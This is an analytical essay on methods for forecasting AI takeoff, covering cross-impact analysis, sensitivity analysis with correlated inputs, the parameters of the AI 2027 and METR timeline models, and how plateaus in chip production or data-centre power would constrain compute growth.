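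People also make the opposite error, often judging a detailed story to be more probable than one of its parts because the details make it vivid. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia article on Yudkowsky's idea, warns that readers who know about the conjunction fallacy may find a long list of stages especially persuasive. That is a fair warning about how people react, but under the upper Fréchet bound a story is never more probable than its least probable part, however closely its assumptions depend on one another. For example, the full story of *AI 2027* cannot be more probable than the specific goals it gives its AIs, which its authors thought improbable.

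A forecaster can leave out any assumption that a rapid takeoff does not need, such as those particular goals or a company like OpenBrain. A rapid takeoff does need enough compute, by one route or another. If a forecaster thinks there is only a 60% chance of that, their probability of a rapid takeoff cannot exceed 60%, however strongly the assumptions depend on one another.

### Cross-impact analysis

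Few people can keep in their heads all the conditional probabilities linking more than a handful of assumptions. Forecasters have had a method for handling them, the cross-impact method, since the 1960s. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, recalls that he and Olaf Helmer began with a promotional board game for Kaiser Aluminum. Each card described a future event and its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened, and if it did, the back of the card listed the changes to make to the probabilities of other events. Gordon and Hayward turned the game into a computer program in 1968.

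The usual version has four steps:

1. Analysts choose the events, usually between 10 and 40.
2. Experts estimate the probability of each event by some future year.
3. For every pair, the experts answer a question of the form "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?"
4. A program plays the game thousands of times and counts how often each event occurs.

In each play, the program picks an event at random and uses a random number to decide whether it occurs. It then adjusts the odds of all the events still undecided and moves on to the next. Odds are the probability that an event occurs divided by the probability that it does not. In one of Gordon's examples, event A has a probability of 25%, or odds of 0.33. If event B occurs, A's probability rises to 60%, or odds of 1.5. So whenever B occurs while A is still undecided, the program multiplies A's odds by 4.5.

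The third step includes a check against the expert's earlier estimates. If event n has a probability of 50% and event m has 60%, they must occur together in at least 10% of possible futures and at most 50%. By these limits, known as the Fréchet bounds, the probability of n given m must lie between 17% and 83%. An expert who answers 95% has contradicted their earlier estimates and has to decide which number to change. Gordon counts what people learn from this as one of the main benefits of the exercise.

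He also acknowledges three weaknesses. The work is tedious, because ten events need 90 conditional probabilities and 40 need 1,560. Nobody has shown that experts judge conditional probabilities better than plain ones. The method also considers only pairs of events.

The five assumptions with a common cause show how much that last weakness can matter. When one assumption holds, the probability of another rises from 70% to 83%, which multiplies its odds by 2.14. The program applies the same multiplier after every success, so once four assumptions have held, it gives the fifth a probability of 98% instead of the correct 90%. The joint probability is then 50% instead of 41%, because the program treats each success as new information when all of them are evidence of the same strong demand. Simulations that sample correlated inputs jointly can avoid this double counting.

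### Cross-impact balances

In 2001, Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, developed a variant of cross-impact analysis that uses no probabilities. He published it in full in 2006. Critics of the older method had argued that expert judgments are too rough to support elaborate calculations. Analysts use Weimer-Jehle's variant, the cross-impact balance, for the simpler task of finding which combinations of circumstances would sustain themselves.

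Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, sets out the procedure. Analysts list the factors and the states each factor can take. Experts score how strongly each state promotes or hinders every state of the other factors, usually from −3 to +3. To test a combination, the analyst adds up the scores that each state receives from the rest of the combination. The combination is consistent if no factor has an alternative state with a higher total than the state it is in. In symbols, a combination z is consistent if, for every factor j and every alternative state l:

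Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

Here zᵢ is the state of factor i, and Cᵢⱼ(k, l) is the effect that state k of factor i has on state l of factor j.

In a small example, power, chips and investment each either grow or stall over the next several years. The scores are illustrative, but their signs follow the earlier table of links. The effect of power on investment could go either way, so its score is zero.

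| If this happens | Power grows | Power stalls | Chips grow | Chips stall | Investment grows | Investment stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grows | | | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Power stalls | | | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chips grow | 0 | 0 | | | +1 | −1 |
| Chips stall | 0 | 0 | | | −1 | +1 |
| Investment grows | +1 | −1 | +2 | −2 | | |
| Investment stalls | −1 | +1 | −2 | +2 | | |

A future in which power stalls while chips and investment grow is inconsistent. Growth in chips scores −1 from power and +2 from investment, a total of +1, while a stall in chips scores −1. Chips therefore keep growing, which keeps investment growing. But investment adds +1 to growth in power and −1 to a stall, so power should be growing too. Of the eight possible combinations, only two are consistent, one in which all three factors grow and one in which all three stall.

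An analyst can also start from an inconsistent combination and repeatedly move every inconsistent factor to its highest-scoring state, which Weimer-Jehle calls succession. If only power stalls, one round leads to growth in all three factors. If investment grows while chips and power stall, the procedure never settles. In the first round, chips and power start growing because investment is growing, while investment stalls because chips have stalled. The next round reverses all three. The cycle resembles boom and bust, but it depends on adjusting all the factors at once. Weimer-Jehle describes other rules for the order of adjustment, which can produce different cycles but always the same consistent combinations.

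The result also depends on the length of the period. Over a single year, new investment produces almost no extra power, so the cells for investment's effect on power can be set to zero. Neither state of power then scores higher, and four combinations are consistent, including stalled power with growing chips and investment. On these scores, such a plateau can last for one year but not for many.

That conclusion assumes that money can eventually buy power. If permits or turbine manufacturing capacity prevented this, the analyst would fix power as stalled and test the other two factors. With the scores in the table, chips and investment could still either grow together or stall together. But if power's effect on chips were scored 3 instead of 1, stalled power would outweigh growing investment and chips would stall. Investment would then stall too, leaving a general plateau as the only consistent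 future. The crucial judgment is therefore whether buyers would work around a power shortage or stop ordering chips.

### Have AI scenario writers used these methods?

Cross-impact analysis has hardly been applied to AI scenarios. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other dangerous industries, explains how AI developers could use it to study how advances in hardware and algorithms affect each other. The review cites a 2023 study that used the method to build scenarios of the global AI landscape. That study appears to be the only published case, and no AI takeoff scenario seems to be based on a cross-impact balance.

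Scenario writers have mostly chosen simpler tools. The OECD (2024) based four scenarios for AI governance on a grid with two dimensions, safety and inclusion. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, combined expert consultation with morphological analysis, which lists the possible values of each factor and combines them into scenarios. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on compute, and extrapolated trends, but does not include cross-impact methods among its main categories.

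Cross-impact balances are more common elsewhere. ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart institute where the method originated, lists energy, climate and sustainability research as the method's typical fields in *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) uses AI models in place of experts to fill in the scores, but its scenarios concern the path to net-zero emissions by 2050.

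The nearest large example is *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025), which models the whole world in 2040 by scoring the links between 11 factors, including energy and the rollout of information technology. More than 1,800 judgments reduced 4.05 million possible combinations to 11 consistent ones. Nine are similar versions of a decline into poverty, authoritarianism and violence, one is a general collapse, and one is a great improvement.

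Consistency measures only whether a combination would sustain itself according to the scores. It does not establish that the consistent combinations are the world's most probable futures, which is how Homer-Dixon and colleagues treat them, because the world may spend decades between such states. Some of their results are also sensitive to small changes in the scores. At least five of the 11 combinations, including the two that attract the most others under succession, have a consistency value of zero, which means that at least one factor has an alternative state that scores just as high. Changing a single judgment by one point could therefore remove any of these combinations from the list.

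A takeoff forecast would need far fewer judgments. A cross-impact analysis of the seven assumptions behind *AI 2027* would require 42 conditional probabilities. The forecasters could publish these probabilities alongside their dates for others to dispute.

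## Sensitivity analysis when inputs move together

Cross-impact methods treat an assumption as either holding or failing. Forecasting models work with amounts instead, such as a growth rate or a doubling time, and a forecaster needs to know how much each amount matters. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, distinguish uncertainty analysis from sensitivity analysis, which modellers often confuse. Uncertainty analysis estimates how uncertain a prediction is, and sensitivity analysis then works out how much of that uncertainty comes from each input.

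### Changing one input at a time

In a one-at-a-time analysis, the modeller sets every input to its central value, moves one to its low and high values, and records how the output changes. The modeller then resets that input and repeats the process with the next. The results are easy to interpret because any change in the output must come from the input that moved.

The drawback of moving one input at a time is that the modeller never tests a combination in which two inputs are unusual at once. Saltelli and colleagues picture the possible values of three inputs as a cube. Starting from the centre, the modeller can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. The reachable points all lie within the largest ball that fits inside the cube, which fills about half the volume. With ten inputs, the equivalent ball fills 0.25% of the space, and with 33, it fills less than a quadrillionth.

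Varying one input at a time does no harm if the inputs' effects add up, but it can mislead badly when one input's effect depends on another. Suppose a company can run only as much compute as both its chips and its power allow, and each currently allows 100 units. Adding 20% more chips or 20% more power alone changes nothing. A one-at-a-time chart would therefore show no benefit from more of either, although adding both would let the company run 120 units.

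Changing one input at a time can also mislead when inputs are correlated. If a modeller cuts compute growth to its lowest value but holds revenue growth at its central value, the result describes a world that will hardly ever occur, even though the arithmetic is right.

### Sampling correlated inputs

Monte Carlo simulation tests combinations of inputs that varying one input at a time would miss. A program draws a value for every input from its probability distribution, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results measures the forecast's uncertainty, as long as the program draws the inputs in realistic combinations.

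The simplest case is an output that is the sum of two equally important inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The logarithm of effective compute has this form, since it adds a contribution from hardware to one from software. If ρ is the correlation between the inputs, the standard deviation of the output is:

√(1² + 1² + 2ρ)

If a forecast is the sum of two inputs that each have a standard deviation of 1 unit, its standard deviation is √2, or 1.41 units, when the inputs are independent. With a correlation of 0.8, it is √3.6, or 1.90 units, so the forecast is about a third more uncertain even though neither input is. The extremes change even more. If both inputs are normally distributed, the chance that both fall more than one standard deviation below average rises from 2.5% to about 10%.

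Modellers usually make simulated inputs move together by specifying a rank correlation or a copula. A rank correlation measures how closely the order of one input's values matches the order of the other's. The program can draw each input separately, then rearrange the draws until high values of one accompany high values of the other as often as the modeller wants.

A copula is a function that describes how the inputs' percentiles go together, whatever the distribution of each input looks like. The most common one, the Gaussian copula, works as follows for a correlation of 0.8:

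1. Draw two independent numbers, z₁ and z₂, from a standard normal distribution.
2. Replace z₂ with 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂, which has a correlation of 0.8 with z₁.
3. Find the percentile of each number in the normal distribution.
4. Give each input the value at that percentile of its own distribution.

The choice of copula matters most for disasters. With a Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.8, when one input is in roughly the worst sixth of its distribution, the other is too about 61% of the time. When one is in its worst hundredth, the other is too only 37% of the time. A blockade of Taiwan or a credit squeeze would push several inputs to their extremes together, so a copula that links extremes more strongly, such as one based on Student's t distribution, would be more realistic.

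### Dividing up the uncertainty

Once a simulation has produced a spread of results, analysts can divide its variance (the square of the standard deviation) among the inputs. The usual tools are Sobol indices. An input's first-order index is the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the forecaster learned that input's true value:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is the output, Xᵢ is the input, and E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average output at a given value of Xᵢ. The total index is the fraction of the variance that would remain if the forecaster learned every input except Xᵢ. With independent inputs, the total index is at least as large as the first-order index, and any difference comes from interactions such as the one between chips and power.

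The table applies these measures to the sum of two inputs.

| | Independent inputs | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the output | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| Change in the output if one input falls by 1 and the other stays fixed | −1 | −1 |
| Expected change on learning that one input is 1 lower | −1 | −1.8 |
| First-order Sobol index of each input | 50% | 90% |
| Total Sobol index of each input | 50% | 10% |
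| Shapley effect of each input | 50% | 50% |

With correlated inputs, the first-order indices add up to 180%. Learning either input also removes most of the uncertainty about the other, so both indices count the same shared variance. The total indices make each input look unimportant, because once the forecaster knows one, the other adds little. Analysts can still calculate Sobol indices for correlated inputs, but *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) explains that they no longer clearly identify where the variability comes from.

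Shapley effects solve this with a rule from game theory for sharing a gain among partners. The analyst adds the inputs in every possible order, records how much extra variance each one explains, and averages over the orders. In the correlated example, an input explains 90% of the variance if it comes first and 10% if it comes second, so its Shapley effect is 50%. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, point out that the effects are never negative and always add up to 100%, which makes it easy to rank inputs by them.

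A high Shapley effect does not prove that an input causes anything. If two inputs determine each other exactly, they receive the same Shapley effect, even if the model's equations use only one of them. To estimate what a plateau would do, a forecaster therefore needs the second and third rows of the table. If compute growth is 1 unit lower because an earthquake has damaged chip factories, the forecast should fall by about 1. If the forecaster knows only that growth is 1 unit lower, and the usual correlation applies, the forecast should fall by 1.8.

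### Correlations in AI models

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, counts 33 parameters in the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model. The AI Futures Project correlates the parameters that govern how quickly AI gets better at coding with those that govern how quickly its research taste improves. As a result, short timelines and fast takeoffs tend to occur in the same simulations.

In 17% of Lifland's simulations, improvements in research taste alone would make progress accelerate at least as strongly as in the takeoff model behind *AI 2027*. Among the simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, the share is 35%. Some of this difference would exist even if the program drew every parameter independently, because a few parameters increase the effect of automation both before and after the superhuman coder arrives. Conversely, a superhuman coder in 2027 is roughly twice as likely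 in the simulations where progress accelerates this strongly as in the full set.

Kokotajlo is not sure that the correlation is right. If coding automation arrives late, companies will have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then. The first methods to succeed will probably also waste compute, which leaves researchers a lot to improve. Both would make a late takeoff extremely fast. But this argument assumes that compute keeps accumulating, so it is much weaker if a shortage of chips or power delays the takeoff.

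Kwa's model for METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is much smaller, with eight parameters. It leaves out research taste and covers only the period before AI research is almost fully automated. The program draws the basic inputs independently, but two exponents it calculates from them are correlated. These exponents set how much research output rises with labour and with compute. Kwa specifies their sum and labour's share of it, so a larger share for labour means a smaller one for compute.

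Drawing the inputs independently probably makes late dates too rare in the model's forecast. In Kwa's analysis, dates after 2036 require both that software improvements quickly get harder to find and that automation responds slowly to better AI. Independent draws seldom produce both, but both would be more likely if AI research turned out to be harder than it looks today. The effect can be large. In the two-input example, a correlation of 0.8 made it about four times as common for both inputs to take disappointing values.

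### One parameter and 21 years

Kwa built the smaller model partly because of one parameter in the larger model, the doubling difficulty growth factor (d). It is the number of orders of magnitude of effective compute needed for one doubling of the time horizon, divided by the number needed for the previous doubling. A value of 1 means exponential growth, and a lower value means superexponential growth. Kwa found that changing d could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and considers the time horizon too poorly defined to settle the value of d.

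The formula for a geometric series explains why the parameter is so powerful. If the first doubling takes one unit of progress, n doublings take:

1 + d + d² + … + dⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

Twenty doublings multiply the time horizon by about a million. They take 20 units if d is 1 but only 10.1 if d is 0.92, a value Lifland has used as a median. At 0.92, even an unlimited number of doublings takes no more than 12.5 units, so the time horizon becomes infinite after a finite amount of progress. The two cases are hard to tell apart from past data, because five doublings take 5 units in one and 4.3 in the other, and measurement noise can easily hide that gap.

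The parameter's effect also depends on the other settings. With Kokotajlo's settings, switching to exponential growth delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Also using the faster doubling time of recent models, about four months, brought it forward to 2030. Kokotajlo also questioned whether the remaining settings should stay fixed, a common problem with changing one input at a time. Someone who expects exponential growth has a different idea of what a long time horizon means, and so might require a different horizon for the Automated Coder.

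A computational physicist who writes as titotal had raised the same issue in June 2025 about the original *AI 2027* timelines model. In its superexponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The modellers used exactly 10% in every simulation, so their spread of dates left out uncertainty about one of the most influential numbers in the model. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the time horizon became infinite after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, whether it started at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. Titotal also fitted two curves to METR's data about equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached only a few months.

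The forecasters accepted several of the criticisms and had already begun to vary the 10% figure in an updated version. Fixing the errors that titotal and another critic had found, along with a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 in the time-horizon version of the model. The probability of reaching that milestone by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

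They kept the assumption of superexponential growth, arguing that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length should have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth can never reach. They also replied that nobody should change the starting horizon alone. Less capable AI should also have a longer doubling time, because the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. This answers the nanosecond example well, but it also means that the two inputs should change together, and users of the model could change them separately. The argument from infinity is weaker support for any particular date, because it doesn't show when growth becomes faster than exponential.

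In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made its forecast less dependent on this parameter by adding the methods based on coding uplift and revenue. Each forecaster now weights the three results themselves, giving uplift the most weight. The forecasters still expect uplift to grow somewhat faster than exponentially, but this assumption affects the forecast much less because fewer doublings remain. Kokotajlo's estimates require a little over four. If each doubling took 8% less progress than the one before, the total progress needed would fall by about 12%, compared with almost half for twenty doublings. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about today's uplift and its doubling time, and better surveys and experiments could reduce it.

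### Replacing a whole set of inputs

Forecasters can also account for the links between inputs without estimating correlations, by replacing several inputs at once with the values of someone who holds a different view. For example, someone who expects slow growth in spending may also expect slow progress in software, and replacing both values together preserves that link.

Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute did this with a model Epoch AI released in May 2023. The model estimates how much training compute an AI would need to produce scientific papers that human judges could not tell from real ones. It then projects when a developer could afford that much compute, and treats that date as the arrival of transformative AI. The replacement values came from a 2022 forecasting tournament with 80 superforecasters, who had strong records on other questions, and 89 experts.

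| | Epoch AI | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency, orders of magnitude a year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.09–0.20 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $60 million (2024) | $35 million (2024) |
| Annual growth in that cost | 34–91% | 6–20% | 6–11% |
| Median arrival of transformative AI | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |
| Probability of arrival by 2050 | 70% | 49% | 38% |

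The experts' inputs moved the median by 16 years, and the superforecasters' inputs moved it by 29. Growth in spending made the most difference, closely followed by software progress. Both are assumptions about what goes into developing AI, not about how capable AI has to be, so the exercise was an early sign of how much a slowdown in investment could push back a forecast date.

Exchanging the three inputs left the rest of the model unchanged, including some very uncertain numbers. One is how much more text human judges need than a perfect judge would to tell AI writing from human writing. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* uses a median of 53 times, with a range from about 10 to 290, based on an internal poll. The tournament's forecasters plainly disagreed with more than the three inputs. With their values, the model gave a 53% or 65% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When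 asked directly, the superforecasters gave 3.75% and the experts 16%, although the question defined transformative AI by its effect on economic growth.

The forecasters' inputs have turned out far too low. The superforecasters' figure for 2024 was below Epoch AI's estimate for 2023. Even at the top of their growth range, the largest training run would cost about $43 million in 2026. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on research computing and infrastructure in the first half of that year, and 1% of that would pay for more than two such runs.

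Software also progressed faster than forecast. Kwa's model assumes software efficiency was growing fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) in January 2026, which is above even Epoch AI's range. The comparison is slightly unfair to the tournament's forecasters, because their question concerned image classification rather than language models, but spending and software progress still both exceeded their expectations.

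An older model by Tom Davidson erred in the same direction. It predicted human-level AI in 2040, but according to the AI Futures Project, both compute and software have grown faster than Davidson assumed. With updated inputs, the model's median moves to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Two cases are too few to estimate a correlation, but they are a reason to doubt simulations that draw compute and software growth independently.

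### Inputs that never vary

All these methods cover only the inputs that the modeler allows to vary. An input that has the same value in every simulation contributes nothing to the variance, so its Sobol indices and Shapley effect are zero, even if changing it would greatly change the result.

Kwa's published chart plots the median year of 99% automation against each parameter while still sampling the others, which is better than holding them at their central values. Two parameters delay automation the most: the diminishing returns exponent and how slowly better AI leads to more automation. The rest have modest effects. But every simulation uses the same compute path, which grows by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029 and more slowly after that, so the chart can't show the effect of a plateau.

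The fixed path also affects the results for other parameters. The division of research output between labour and compute hardly changes the date, which Kwa attributes to both growing quickly. If compute stopped growing, that explanation would no longer apply, and a parameter that has little effect in the chart could become important.

The AI Futures Model has the same limitation. Its three methods for estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive share one projection of compute and staff, so agreement between them isn't evidence about what would happen if compute and staff grew differently. In August, Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, noted that nobody had updated this projection since December and that he had since come to expect more investment.

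An omitted input can be the largest source of uncertainty. Suppose a model's dates have a standard deviation of 2 years when compute keeps growing, which is a variance of 4. Including a 20% chance of a plateau that delays the date by 5 years, independently of everything else, adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 5² = 4, for a total variance of 8. The plateau then accounts for half of the variance, up from zero in the original simulations.

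Modellers have an incentive to leave such inputs out. Saltelli and colleagues cite the econometrician Edward Leamer's suggestion that people avoid thorough sensitivity analysis because it can produce an inconveniently wide range of results. A forecast that allows for both steady growth and a plateau is less striking than one that assumes only growth.

Rerunning the model with a flat compute path still changes only one input at a time. Kwa's model also has research staff doubling every year until 2029. If compute stopped growing because AI companies had run out of money, they would probably stop hiring as well, and a test that kept the staff doubling would underestimate the delay. If the cause were a shortage of electrical transformers for data centres, the companies could keep hiring, and the original staffing path might be reasonable.

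## What a plateau in energy or chips means

A plateau is an end to growth in a physical input such as chips or electricity. It can affect the new supply that arrives each year or the installed stock. A forecaster has to say which, because a stock keeps growing for as long as new supply exceeds what wears out. Four cases need separate treatment:

- Slower growth: each year's new supply is larger than the last, but by less than before.
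- Flat production: the same amount of new supply arrives every year.
- Flat stock: new supply only replaces what wears out.
- Sudden loss: production or running capacity drops within months, for example because of a blockade.

### Freezing chip production

The compute forecast in AI 2027 covers both chips and power, so anyone can freeze one of them and recalculate the rest.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
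|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chips, million H100e | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Stock at the end of the year, million H100e | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Power per H100e, watts | 1,000 | 750 | 700 | 550 |
| Total power for AI data centres, GW | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |

If production froze at the 25 million H100e projected for 2026, the stock would still grow from 40 million to 65, 90 and 115 million over the next three years. Its annual growth rate would fall from 63% to 38% and then 28%, compared with 150% for 2027 in the original forecast. The table below shows very different totals for the other cases. Slower growth means that production rises by 25% a year, and the sudden loss is the earlier blockade example, with production stuck at 6 million H100e a year.

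| Stock, million H100e | Slower growth | Flat production | Flat stock | Sudden loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| End of 2027 | 71 | 65 | 40 | 46 |
| End of 2028 | 110 | 90 | 40 | 52 |
| End of 2029 | 159 | 115 | 40 | 58 |
| Growth in 2029 | 44% | 28% | 0% | 12% |

After one year, slower growth and flat production differ by only 6 million H100e. That is too little to detect, because the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database mostly span a factor of about two. A forecaster watching only the stock might need two or three years to tell them apart.

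These totals assume that chips never wear out. Epoch AI's database also leaves out retirements, which is reasonable while the stock is growing fast, because most of the chips are then from the last two years. Retirements matter much more in a plateau. If chips last four years, as AI 2027 assumes, flat production leads to a flat stock. By the end of 2029 every working chip would date from 2026 or later, and the total would stay at 4 × 25 = 100 million H100e. After the sudden loss, the stock would shrink to 24 million by the end of 2030. Holding the stock at 40 million would take about 10 million new H100e a year, so it would stay flat at that level only if production fell 60% below its 2026 level.

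Freezing production in H100e also assumes that chips stop improving. If factories made the same area of chips every year but performance per unit of area kept rising by 35% a year, as AI 2027 expects, production would go from 25 million H100e to 34, 46 and 62 million. The stock would then reach 181 million at the end of 2029 instead of 115 million. Performance recently grew faster than chip numbers at Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips. It shipped about 65% more chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the increase in compute at 100%, because the newer chips are more powerful. "Chip production has stopped growing" could therefore mean that the number of chips is flat or that their total performance is flat, and these are quite different futures.

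The leading companies could delay the effect by buying a larger share of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI compute running at the end of 2025. If world production stopped growing but a company multiplied its share by 1.5 each year, the rate in AI 2027, its compute would still grow 2.4 times in the first year and 1.9 times in the third. A company that began with 10% of the world's compute would need 34% by then, so buying a larger share could delay the effect for a few years at most.

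### Freezing power

If chips keep improving but AI data centres get no more power than the 29 GW projected for 2026, compute could still grow by about a third, from 40 million to about 53 million H100e. This assumes that each H100e draws 550 watts, the figure for 2027 chips.

To get the whole gain of 13 million H100e, operators would have to replace every old chip, installing 53 million new H100e. At AI 2027's cost of $15,000 per H100e, this could cost nearly $800 billion, less whatever they saved by reusing buildings. Replacing the oldest chips is the most worthwhile. Removing one H100e of 2024 hardware, which draws 1,000 watts, frees enough power for 1.8 new ones, compared with only 1.3 for one made in 2026. Lee and Greenbaum report that data centres designed less than two years ago may lack the power and cooling equipment for the next generation of chips, so operators can't always put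 new racks where the old ones stood.

The 550-watt figure itself looks reasonable. AI 2027 bases it on a forecast that Nvidia's Rubin chip will match six H100s and draw about 3,300 watts, including its share of the data centre's other power use. Lee and Greenbaum assume 3,000 watts plus 20% for cooling and other overheads, which comes to 600 watts per H100e.

If power stayed flat for many years and operators replaced chips on a regular schedule, compute would grow as fast as chips' energy efficiency improved. AI 2027 assumes that efficiency improves by 26% a year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives roughly 40% a year for leading chips, although its example implies 32%. In that example, Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of four years earlier. A reasonable range for compute growth under an energy plateau is therefore 26% to 40%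 a year, compared with about 160% recently.

This growth depends on a supply of better chips, and with no new chips compute wouldn't grow at all. If chip production also stayed at 25 million H100e a year, operators could replace only the least efficient part of the stock in 2027. The new chips would draw about 14 GW, so operators would have to switch off about 17 million H100e of older chips to free that power. Compute would rise by about 20%, to about 48 million H100e.

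An energy plateau would also limit how much buyers can usefully spend on chips. Epoch AI finds that computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so a dollar's worth of AI chips has needed roughly the same power across generations. If the power supply stopped growing, buyers could keep replacing their chips, but the value of the hardware they could run at any one time would stop growing too.

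### The smaller of two limits

The compute that the world can run is the smaller of two quantities:

running compute = min(installed chips, available power ÷ power per H100e)

If suppliers delivered all 60 million H100e projected for 2027 while power stayed at 29 GW, the world would own 100 million H100e but could run at most 53 million. Another 10 million chips of the same generation would add no usable computing power, while another gigawatt would let operators run 1.8 million more H100e. If instead chip production froze at 25 million and power grew to 62 GW as planned, the 65 million H100e in existence would need about 43 GW. That would leave 19 GW unused, and more power stations would not speed up AI.

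The same rule explains why adding data centres in one region may not increase the world's total compute. *Europe 2031*, a scenario about European AI policy, considers a future in which Europe triples its share of AI compute to 15%. Its compute forecast assumes that the world total would hardly change, because chip suppliers already produce close to their maximum. Europe's extra chips would come mainly out of America's share.

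In practice the limits are less strict than the formula, because companies can partly replace one input with another. More efficient chips save power, and companies can generate electricity on site with gas turbines or fuel cells instead of waiting for the grid. They can also build abroad. *Europe 2031* attributes almost 24 GW to countries outside the United States, China and Europe that have gigawatt-scale announcements, including 5 GW to the United Arab Emirates, but warns that the largest of these projects may be riskier than those in America or Europe.

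Each substitute has its own limit. On-site generation still needs turbines, foreign sites still need transformers and permits, and efficient chips come from the same few factories as all other chips. Power can't replace chips to a comparable extent, since extra electricity is useful only for keeping older, less efficient chips in service. A power shortage is therefore easier to work around than an equally large chip shortage.

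### The chip supply chain

The production of AI chips is itself limited by the scarcest of three inputs: logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. The logic die does the calculations, and HBM holds the data and feeds it to the logic die at high speed. Advanced packaging joins the two more closely than ordinary assembly methods can. TSMC makes nearly all of the logic dies and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

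The bottleneck has moved along this chain as suppliers expanded. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a packaging shortage in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four largest American designers of AI chips took nearly all of TSMC's output. The shortage eased as TSMC raised its packaging capacity from roughly 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. Chip production rose as a result, but only to the limit set by memory, which had become the tightest component.

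Memory production is hard to expand quickly, and each generation of chips needs more memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. Memory rose from around half of the cost of an AI chip's components at the start of 2024 to two-thirds at the end of 2025. Some chips avoid high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Cerebras builds a processor the size of a whole wafer and puts the memory on the processor itself, but each one holds only 44 gigabytes, so a large model has to be spread over many of these very expensive processors.

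Logic wafers have been less of a constraint, because AI companies can take them from other customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four designers used more than 90% of the world's supply of advanced packaging and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced logic. If wafer production stopped growing, AI chip designers could in principle still expand about eightfold by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. They have no such room to expand in HBM and packaging, so if the total supply of either stopped growing, AI chip production would soon stop growing too.

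That reserve is shrinking as AI chips take a growing share of the wafers. New wafer capacity depends on lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced type. *Europe 2031* forecasts about 700 of these machines by 2031. If half of their capacity went to AI, they could produce enough chips between 2026 and 2031 to fill 390 to 430 GW of data centres. The scenario's forecast is about 370 GW in 2031, so lithography would slow growth in those years but not end it.

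The longer the supply chain, the later a sudden loss of supply affects data centres. TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before finished chips ship, and installation can take another three months, so if TSMC's factories stopped tomorrow, data centres could go on adding chips for about seven months. If the data centres lost power instead, running compute would fall immediately.

### The power supply chain

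An AI data centre needs a source of electricity, a way to bring it to the site, and equipment to distribute it inside. Usually, a utility supplies the power over the grid. The operator needs permission to connect, and the utility may have to build new lines, substations and power stations before it can supply the site. Transformers convert the electricity to a usable voltage, and switchgear controls its flow. Lee and Greenbaum list both among the items with long delivery times, along with turbines and cooling systems.

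The grid connection is often the slowest step. *The AI race is hitting an energy wall* (Mills, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs figures showing that the median American power project takes about five years to go from applying for a connection to operating commercially. Around 2,600 GW of generation and storage is waiting to connect, more than twice the capacity already on the grid, although many of these projects will never go ahead.

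The table compares the delays in both chains. The grid figure is Goldman's, and the rest are estimates by Epoch AI.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | 6 months |
| Getting advanced lithography machines | 12–18 months |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| Building a very large power station | 2–3 years |
| Building a leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |
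| Connecting a US power project to the grid | 5 years |

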